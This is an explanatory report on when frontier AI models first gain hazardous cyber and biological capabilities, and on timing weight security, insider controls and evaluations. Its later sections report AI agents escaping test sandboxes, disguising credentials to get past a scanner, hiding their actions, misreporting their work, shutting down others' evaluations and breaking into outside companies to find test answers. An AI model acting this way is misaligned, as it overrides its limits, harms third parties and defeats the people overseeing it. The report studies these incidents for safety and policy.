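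However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 rarely proposed ideas that reviewers considered new, and tended to over-complicate its designs. The model also went along with flawed plans, sometimes after it had noticed the flaw. None of the five three-person teams in the catastrophic-scenario trial produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

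Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but added that substitution for world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". This supports at most the conclusion that the CB-2 capability had probably not arrived by June 2026. It doesn't clearly rule the capability out, or establish a date by which it had arrived.

### Deciding before the answer is in

Developers often have to act on results like these. In a precautionary decision, a developer applies the protections for a threshold because it can't rule out that the model meets that threshold.

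Anthropic made such a decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the company's ASL-3 protections, which are designed mainly to keep sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from misusing or stealing a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4 did so much better on the relevant tests that Anthropic could not rule out that the new model needed them. Anthropic applied the protections without having determined that Opus 4 met the threshold, and said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model did not meet it.

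The Sonnet 3.7 result gives an earliest date for the capability, but the Opus 4 result doesn't give a latest one, because "cannot rule out" is compatible with the capability being absent. A year later, Anthropic still treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model without being certain that it was one. This repeated caution has kept the safeguards in place, but the date when the capability first existed remains unknown.

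OpenAI's decision on Astra led to a firmer answer. A model meets the company's Critical level for cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. After only a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra met this level, and it told a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

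The formal designation came on 1 September. By then, experts had used Astra to build a complete attack on a hardened browser. When someone opened a web page, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Experts had also used Astra to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Astra's confirmation date is 6 August, because the definition counts the day on which a developer can no longer rule the threshold out. Using 1 September instead would put it 26 days later. Neither is the existence date. The version that OpenAI tested in early August could probably already do what the experts demonstrated later, in which case the capability existed before confirmation. But OpenAI did not say in its September post which versions the experts had used, and it had continued some smaller-scale training after a two-week pause.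 The August version may have fallen just short and a later one may not have, in which case confirmation came before the capability existed.

The earlier example with weekly snapshots shows both possibilities. Suppose the week-2 snapshot clearly fails, the week-4 snapshot gives a doubtful result that leads the developer to act, and the week-6 snapshot clearly passes. The confirmation date is week 4. If the capability appeared in week 3, the developer confirmed it a week late. If it appeared in week 5, the developer acted a week early, and the week-6 result correctly described a model that did not yet exist when the developer acted. If later snapshots never pass, the developer has a confirmation date for a capability the model never had.

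A precautionary rule tends to bring the confirmation date forward, because a developer that waits for a clear pass can confirm a capability only after it has arrived. But some confirmation dates will then refer to models that never had the hazardous capability, so some of the dates will be too early for forecasters who use them as a record of when capabilities arrived.

### Does a test result mean real danger?

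These methods establish only when a model could first do something in a test. Someone with bad intentions also needs materials, equipment, patience and practical skill, and a model that writes a good protocol may be little use to a person who can't keep cells alive. Anthropic acknowledges that in its own trial there would be a large gap between a perfect protocol and a successful experiment. On this view, the existence date in biology may be little more than the date of an impressive test score.

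The best evidence for this objection is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the techniques. All had internet access, and 77 also had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

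Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% of their users succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, though that difference just missed statistical significance. People with the models also got further through the steps of most tasks.

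So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that a model makes success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

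The trial is also relevant to Anthropic's decision about Opus 4. If the threshold requires a large increase in what novices can do in the lab, Anthropic probably applied its protections before any model reached it. Acting early was a fairly small drawback of caution, given what the company was guarding against.

The models in the trial did not give novices large practical help, which puts the arrival of that capability after the summer of 2025. The trial can't show whether later models have it. The results appeared in February 2026, when the tested models were already about half a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The newer evidence, including the crop-disease exercise, comes from work on paper. It suggests that the models have improved a great deal as scientific advisers, but leaves open how much that improvement helps in the laboratory.

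The existence date is meant to come before any harm. A developer that waited for proof of harm would learn the date too late to protect the weights or prepare its safeguards. If paper tests overstate the danger, the developer can define the threshold in terms of laboratory success and test for that, though each test will take months.

The objection is also much weaker for hacking, because the test and the real act are nearly the same. When Astra broke out of a hardened browser, it used flaws in real software that an attacker with the same access could also have used. A dated cyber result from a helpful-only model can therefore show, without other evidence, that the capability existed by that date, which a dated biology result can't yet do.

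## Which date should set the security of model weights?

A developer should have a model's weights secured by the date the model first has a hazardous capability, because anyone who steals the weights gets that capability whether or not the developer has released anything. Strong protection takes a year or more to build, so the developer has to forecast that date and start work before training the model.

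### The argument for the existence date

The argument has four premises:

1. A thief gets the weights without the safeguards that surround them.
2. A thief can remove the refusal training that is in the weights.
3. A thief can steal the weights from the day they exist.
4. Nobody can undo a theft.

The first premise holds because classifiers, account checks and monitoring all run on the developer's servers, so they do nothing to stop someone who runs a stolen copy on other machines. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led a study of weight theft at the American research organisation RAND, put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running a large model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Both figures are old, but running a stolen model is still far cheaper than training a new one.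 The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but more people know it than have access to the weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights file.

The second premise rests on the experiments with open-weight models described earlier, in which a short round of training removed refusals. Sometimes the thief could skip that training by stealing a helpful-only version that the developer keeps. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists other risky models that companies hold internally, including some given extra training on dangerous material to find the limit of their abilities. Companies may never evaluate some of these versions, since only a small team uses them. A developer that secures only the version it plans to sell could therefore leave a more dangerous one poorly guarded.

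The third premise is almost true by definition, but it is easy to forget. RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, a public service, and installation on another organisation's computers. The first three normally begin before release.

The fourth premise comes partly from METR, which points out that a developer can take a model off the market or stop its staff from using it, and either step ends the risk from that use. Stopping a training run doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights can still be stolen. The developer could delete them, but it would lose its investment, and any copy already stolen would remain. Withdrawing a model can't undo an attack that a customer has already carried out with it, but it does prevent the next one, whereas the developer can't stop a thief from using stolen weights.

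### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). They interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery. They also estimated which kinds of attackers could use each method. A security level (SL) describes the attackers a system can probably stop, and RAND suggests measures for reaching each level.

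| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | multifactor login, access logs, standard security products |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | restricted software for reaching the weights, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
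| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much a state cares about the target. RAND's SL4 covers operations that attackers can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the few that the most capable states prioritize.

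SL3 is the first level on the scale that includes insiders, and Nevo's example in the podcast shows why they are hard to guard against. Suppose a company gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident that each of them would never leak the file. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 20 such employees, it is about 67%. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The dispute matters less if staff use the weights through software that prevents copying.

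The hardware limits at SL4 slow theft because the weights file is so large. If the weights took up five terabytes, for example, a thief could copy them in under an hour and a half over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. If the hardware let out only a megabyte per second, the copy would take 58 days, during which the developer might notice. RAND's experts argued over this measure too, because some thought it would severely restrict legitimate work.

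Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better treated as informed targets than as guarantees.

### How early the work has to start

Nevo and colleagues give two estimates of how long improvements take, but neither is for a single security level. They think a developer that prioritized their urgent recommendations could achieve most of them within about a year. These include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and hiring outsiders to simulate realistic attacks, and most are part of SL3. They think the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the equipment did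 not exist.

If a capability appears on day E and the protection takes time L to build, the developer has to start building by E − L. Mythos Preview probably had its hacking ability by 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff received the model. For protection that takes a year to be ready by then, work would have had to start by February 2025, three months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. For protection that takes five years, it would have had to start by February 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A developer that started only after the announcement on 7 April 2026 would have finished the one-year measures in April 2027.

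A developer can't know E in advance, so it has to rely on a forecast. OpenAI's policy already requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" its Critical level, whether or not the company releases them.

Developers can reduce how far ahead they need to forecast by doing the slowest work first. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out to do this in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. The draft is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It proposes an isolated network with sealed-off areas for the weights, in buildings that meet standards for handling secret intelligence. AI chips would also need new security features. Chip designers need years to develop those, and a developer that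 approaches them after a design is finished can't change it.

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A developer prepared in this way would need to forecast a dangerous capability only six months ahead. It would still have to decide long before any date outsiders see. For Mythos Preview, it would have had to decide by late August 2025.

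The developer could also be wrong about the date, or about whether the capability will arrive at all. Strict security has drawbacks for safety as well as profit. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal essay by a staff member at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that strict security would slow research considerably. Fewer people could use the newest models, many experiments would need approval, and researchers might not be allowed to export large amounts of data. Safety research could suffer more than other research, because much of it depends on wide access to the best models.

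This is a reasonable argument against turning on the strictest measures years early. It is a much weaker argument against preparing the buildings and hardware, because they don't restrict anybody's experiments until the developer uses them. A false alarm then wastes money and causes some months of inconvenience, which is less serious than the theft of the weights that could follow a late forecast.

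### Where developers stood in 2026

The leading developers do not appear to publish their security level (SL) on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that none do, and estimates that most are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated in July 2025 that no company met SL3. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

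Different people made these estimates, and the companies have not released enough detail for anyone to check them, so they do not establish a year of progress. The essay does give some evidence of stronger measures. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a control that lets only approved programs run, which RAND would expect at SL4. It also describes limits on how fast data can leave, but these operate in the network, while SL4 requires them in the hardware.

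Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers attacks by the company's own employees, criminals and other non-state attackers. It covers state programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". This standard is close to SL3. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy Anthropic adopted in 2026, the company still applies the ASL-3 protections to its models and refers to SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it needs to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness, including its security against theft.

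If these accounts are right, the companies had models that could break into major browsers while their security was mainly suited to stopping criminals. A capable state that made those weights a priority could probably have stolen them. That security still matters because it reduces the number of possible thieves. *Implications of the AI security gap* points out that a leading state would not want terrorists to have the model either and might keep a stolen copy to itself, in which case the date when the public could misuse the model would not change.

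### What a late start costs

The effect of timing is easier to see with numbers. The numbers in this example are invented, since there are no reliable public figures for the monthly chance of weight theft. If p₁ is the chance of theft in the first month after the capability exists, p₂ the chance in the second, and so on, then the risk over n months is

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Here each p is the chance of theft in that month, given that no theft has happened yet. With a 1% chance every month, the risk over a year is 1 − 0.99^12, or 11.4%.

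Suppose the developer releases the model after four months, and the monthly chance is 3% before release and 1% afterwards. The risk over the year is 1 − 0.97^4 × 0.99^8, or 18.3%. The risk over the four months before release is 11.5%, slightly more than over a whole year at 1%. A developer that started counting at release would include only the last eight months and estimate the risk at 7.7%.

Suppose the developer can buy better security that cuts the monthly chance of theft to 0.5%. If it is ready on the existence date, the risk over the year falls to 5.8%. If it is ready only on the release date, the risk is 15.0%, because the weights have weaker protection between the two dates.

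### Are unreleased models easier to steal?

The example uses 3% on the assumption that a model is more exposed before release, which may be wrong. Maheshwari and colleagues think that stealing an internally held model is probably no easier than stealing a released one, and possibly harder. If the figures are reversed, with 1% a month for the four months before release and 3% a month for the eight months after, the risk over the year rises to 24.7%, of which only 3.9 percentage points come before release.

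Release probably increases the risk of theft. To serve millions of customers, a developer may have to put copies of the weights on more machines at more sites, and may rely on cloud companies and other vendors. RAND lists extra copies and vendors among the routes for theft. Serving the public also requires an internet connection, and RAND did not think anyone could defend a connected system against a determined, highly capable state with the tools available in 2024. Before release, a developer can keep the weights on an isolated network, although its researchers will find this inconvenient.

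Hiding a model's existence or abilities also gives it some protection, as METR concedes even though it wants companies to disclose more about their internal models. An announcement can remove that protection without giving outsiders any legitimate way to use the model. In May 2026, someone who wanted Mythos Preview's abilities knew that the model existed but could not sign up for it, which made theft more attractive than it would be for a model on sale. Maheshwari and colleagues expect theft to become more attractive if the gap between internal and public models widens.

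But secrecy is unreliable. Outsiders found Anthropic's unpublished drafts 12 days before the planned announcement. Secrecy also does little against employees, or against a state that already has access to the company's systems and will take whatever it finds.

These objections bear on how the risk is spread over time, but they don't show that the months before release are safe. Protection still has to begin on the existence date, and it may need to increase at release or after an announcement. A developer could reasonably save some of its most expensive measures for later if it can show why secrecy and isolation keep the early risk low.

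Protection also has to last. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives. Nevo said they do to some extent in a race between countries, but that a model someone could use to do something terrible remains just as dangerous when its developer has a better one. RAND's summary suggests a different end point for protection by advising developers to consider whether people can already get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, guarding the old weights does little to prevent misuse.

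The existence date is too late to start protecting the techniques behind a model. They exist before the model does, and a rival that learns them can train its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats these techniques separately from model weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some can leak in a short conversation. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology.

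### When intruders get access but not the weights

An intruder can use a model without having its weights, although people often describe any unauthorised use as theft of the model. The clearest case is the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, which began on the day Anthropic announced the model.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises what Bloomberg reported two weeks later. A small group that met in a private chat to collect information about unreleased models had guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's usual address format. At least one person involved worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had been using the model regularly, and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

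Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, and still had access when the article appeared on 23 April.

The group could send requests to Mythos Preview and read its answers, but none of these reports suggests that it obtained the weights. In April, while still investigating possible access through a vendor's environment, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone any further or affected its core systems.

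David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also argued that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. A state could well have got the same kind of access, but the incident is not evidence that any state did. It also shows very little about how well Anthropic guarded the weights.

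Anthropic could cut off the vendor's access, change the address and search its records for what the group had asked. None of that would help against someone running a stolen copy of the model. An intruder with access can also train another model on the answers, which is called distillation, but that is a slower way to copy some of the model's abilities.

RAND's levels measure protection against theft of the weights, and RAND explicitly excludes misuse of a developer's legitimate services from its study. A company could reach SL5 for its weights and still let an unauthorized person get a contractor's login. Controls on partners and vendors have to be ready when limited access begins, which for Mythos Preview was before the announcement.

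## Which date governs risk from employees and from agents used inside the company?

A company's employees and its AI agents, which are models with tools that let them run commands or write code on their own, can misuse the company's models without breaking in. The risk from the few employees who handle helpful-only models starts on the capability-existence date, because a capable snapshot can give them hazardous help as soon as it exists. The risk from other employees, and from agents doing ordinary company work, starts on the internal-use date.

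Public release changes neither date and doesn't end the risk, since a company can keep a helpful-only version for its own tests long after it releases the safeguarded one. A precaution that begins at release would never begin for a model that stays in-house, like Anthropic's Model 2. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

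### Means, motive and opportunity

Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a framework for judging these risks in April 2026, in a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. They distinguish two sources of harm. Insider threats are employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with a model, possibly for a foreign government. Autonomous misbehaviour is a model taking harmful actions on its own initiative. Either can lead to sabotage of the company's research, direct misuse such as a large cyberattack, or a copy of the model's weights leaving the company.

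For both employees and agents, the company has to ask whether the person or model has the means to cause harm, a motive to do so, and an opportunity to do it undetected. Harm requires all three, so ruling out one would be enough, but the guide recommends gathering evidence on each in case one argument fails. The argument that the means are missing weakens as models improve. The argument that the opportunity is missing depends on controls that the company keeps testing by trying to break them. According to the guide, motive is likely to matter most in the long run, when capable models have wide access to company systems.

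Applied to a helpful-only model that can find and exploit software flaws, the framework gives this:

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | the person's own skills plus the model's full ability, since it rarely refuses | background checks, past security violations, signs of outside pressure | how many people have access, and whether anyone reads the logs |
| Agent | the same ability, plus whatever tools the testers attach | behaviour in tests, which may differ from behaviour in real use | network connections, permissions and monitoring in the test environment |

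The company made this version to show the model's full ability, so it can't argue that the means are missing. From the day the version exists, its case has to rest on the other two columns.

The guide measures an insider's means by comparison with public models, so an internal model that helps an employee no more than a public one adds nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee planning an attack has a 2% chance of success with public models and a 10% chance with a helpful-only one. The insider uplift is 8 percentage points. If the company releases the model with effective safeguards, the employee's chance with public models is still 2%, so the uplift stays at 8 points. If someone then publishes a bypass that gives everyone the full ability, the uplift falls to zero, because anyone with the same skills now has the same 10% chance as the employee. Insider uplift therefore lasts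 for the access interval.

This comparison works for direct misuse. It is less useful for sabotage and theft, because an employee who tampers with the training of the next model is exploiting a position inside the company, which the public doesn't gain by downloading a model.

Anthropic's virology protocol trial came close to measuring insider uplift, because it compared the helpful-only Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, a model already on sale. But the participants were biologists with PhDs, and most people with access to a helpful-only model probably are not, so the results apply more to a rare kind of insider than to the typical one.

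### What a 24-hour review caught and missed

In February 2026, Anthropic tried to check Mythos Preview for autonomous misbehaviour before the internal-use date. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot once it passed the capability and safety tests run during training. This time, Anthropic had specialists run about a dozen quick checks in parallel during the 24-hour block on its coding agents.

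They ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour and tested a variant altered to be less likely to notice it was being tested. They replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents, and checked for sandbagging and for skill at evading safeguards. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure, and the reviewers found no sign that it was pursuing goals of its own. But they found that it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, such as by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew to be wrong. The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders lifted the block.

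The worst behaviour appeared only in later testing and internal use. The model escaped from a closed test computer, as instructed, but then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Early versions also searched for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in a few cases hid what they had done. One published internal technical material on a public site against the user's wishes. Another was asked to stop a single evaluation and shut down everyone's similar evaluations. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions from before its most effective corrective training. It admits it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

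Part of the explanation is that these behaviors are rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a tester who read 1,000 completions would have a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so almost no one-day test could be expected to find one.

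Anthropic adds that its automated auditor struggles to imitate very long working sessions, where much of the trouble arose. Testing with only a small group also limited the variety of tasks. The company still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots. A short review can stop an obviously dangerous model, but monitoring has to catch less obvious dangers, so it needs to be running by the internal-use date.

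The review also did not address the risk from insiders. The testing group already had the model during those 24 hours, and the block on coding agents did not affect anyone working with a helpful-only version.

### A model that OpenAI took back from its staff

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave staff limited, monitored access to the model, which then misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered.

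During one experiment, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal channel. The benchmark's instructions called for a public submission, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and followed them instead. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record entries credited the idea. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner.

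OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks.

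A company can therefore withdraw a model from its staff after internal use begins, as it can withdraw a public release. But Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* estimates that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the unauthorised posting.

### Harm during testing

The internal-use date is too late for agents that a company is still training or testing. This became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

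OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had been taking a test of hacking ability. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. All of them had been set to refuse less and ran without the classifiers that OpenAI uses for its customers. The models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no open internet access and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI had never planned to sell the unreleased model, which did most of the damage.

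Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on the company's site. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, though OpenAI found no comparable compromise elsewhere.

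Agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, although the company found no effect on customer data. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the unreleased model, and paused a form of training on its latest models intended for release. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes significant costs and delays to its research.

An agent in one of OpenAI's training runs first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company failed to act on several such warnings.

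In the IAPS framework's terms, the agents had the means because they could find unreported flaws. Their opportunity came from a shared software service that could reach the internet. Their motive was narrow, since the evidence suggests that they were trying to pass the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

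Most of the protection that customers' use would have had was missing. OpenAI later tested how often its models attack the surrounding infrastructure, and found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it improved them with hindsight from this incident, so a different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

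The incident shows a difficulty with the capability-existence date. To learn whether a model meets a threshold, a developer has to test it with its safeguards off and a great deal of computing, which makes an accident more likely. Because the developer doesn't yet know what the model can do, the test environment has to be secure enough to contain the capability the developer suspects.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Across six of them, models had got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the breaches mainly to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was. The models had their safety training but not the usual classifiers and monitoring.

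- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It kept going after recognising that the system was real.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed on a public registry for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It had suspected early on that this would be a real attack, then talked itself out of the idea.
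- An internal research model broke into a company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs. It is somewhat encouraged that only the newest model stopped, but acknowledges that three cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The earliest breach was in April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

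In both companies' incidents, the harm came from models or configurations that the public had never been able to use. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 also have versions with safeguards, and Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. The two research models harmed outsiders even though neither had a public version.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It judged that they lacked the means to make one hard to shut down, but expected that to change within months. The report may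 be somewhat too favourable because companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and METR let them redact much of it.

### Are staff too few to matter?

The obvious objection is that a company has few staff, vets them and logs their activity, whereas the public includes millions of strangers. Suppose that one person in 100,000, in either group, would seriously try to cause a catastrophe in a given year. Among 2,000 staff, the expected number of attempts would be 0.02 a year. Among 20 million users of a public service, it would be 200, and even if safeguards stopped 99% of them, two would get through.

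On these invented numbers, public risk after release is a hundred times as large, so the objection is right about that period. Before release, however, the public contributes nothing, and apart from theft by outsiders, nearly all the risk comes from staff and agents. One in 100,000 may also be too low for staff, since foreign intelligence services have particular reason to recruit them. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by Maheshwari and colleagues, says the company's security does not yet cover sophisticated insiders.

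The people with special access are also sometimes numerous or poorly vetted. Outside vendors had screened the roughly 50,000 outside contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological-weapon classifiers. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's report, many vendors' checks could not have stopped even people with basic training, the group that the CB-1 threshold concerns. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended, unlogged conversations with the models. Their models were not necessarily helpful-only, so refusal training may still have protected against some misuse.

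Logs help only if somebody reads them in time. Anthropic found its April breach in July, after another company's accident prompted it to look. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the Hugging Face attack began. Vetting employees does not address the risk from agents, which a company can start in large numbers within minutes.

There is much less evidence about malicious employees, and none of the incidents in this section involved one. The closest documented case is the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview by a group with a link to an Anthropic contractor. It reportedly led to no attacks, which is mildly reassuring, but powerful internal models are recent, and a careful insider would try to leave no trace.

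To estimate the risk properly, outsiders would need to know how many people can use helpful-only models, how many can copy or retrain the weights, and how often companies flag someone for suspicious use. They would also need experiments that compare internal models with public ones for the kinds of people who have access. Maheshwari and colleagues ask companies to report all of this, but mostly to regulators in confidence, because a detailed account of the controls would help an employee get around them.

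## When can other developers or open-weight models supply the same capability?

A company can guard its weights, vet its staff and contain its agents, and still lose control of a capability because another developer trains a model that has it too. If the second model is closed, the public needs to get past only the weaker of the two developers' safeguards. If it has open weights, anyone can remove its refusals, so even a perfectly careful first developer can delay public misuse only until that model is released.

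Rival developers of closed models can be only days behind, while open-weight models take longer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI must have been developing its model long before the announcement.

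### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This standard is lenient towards open-weight models, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times on resampled benchmark results and counted one as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the runs. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

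Epoch thinks the true gap may be even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. The index also leaves out closed models that companies have not released.

UK AISI measured hacking separately, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

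The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The upper figure is less certain because the institute has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The institute also made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so the open-weight models may be slightly more capable than their scores indicate.

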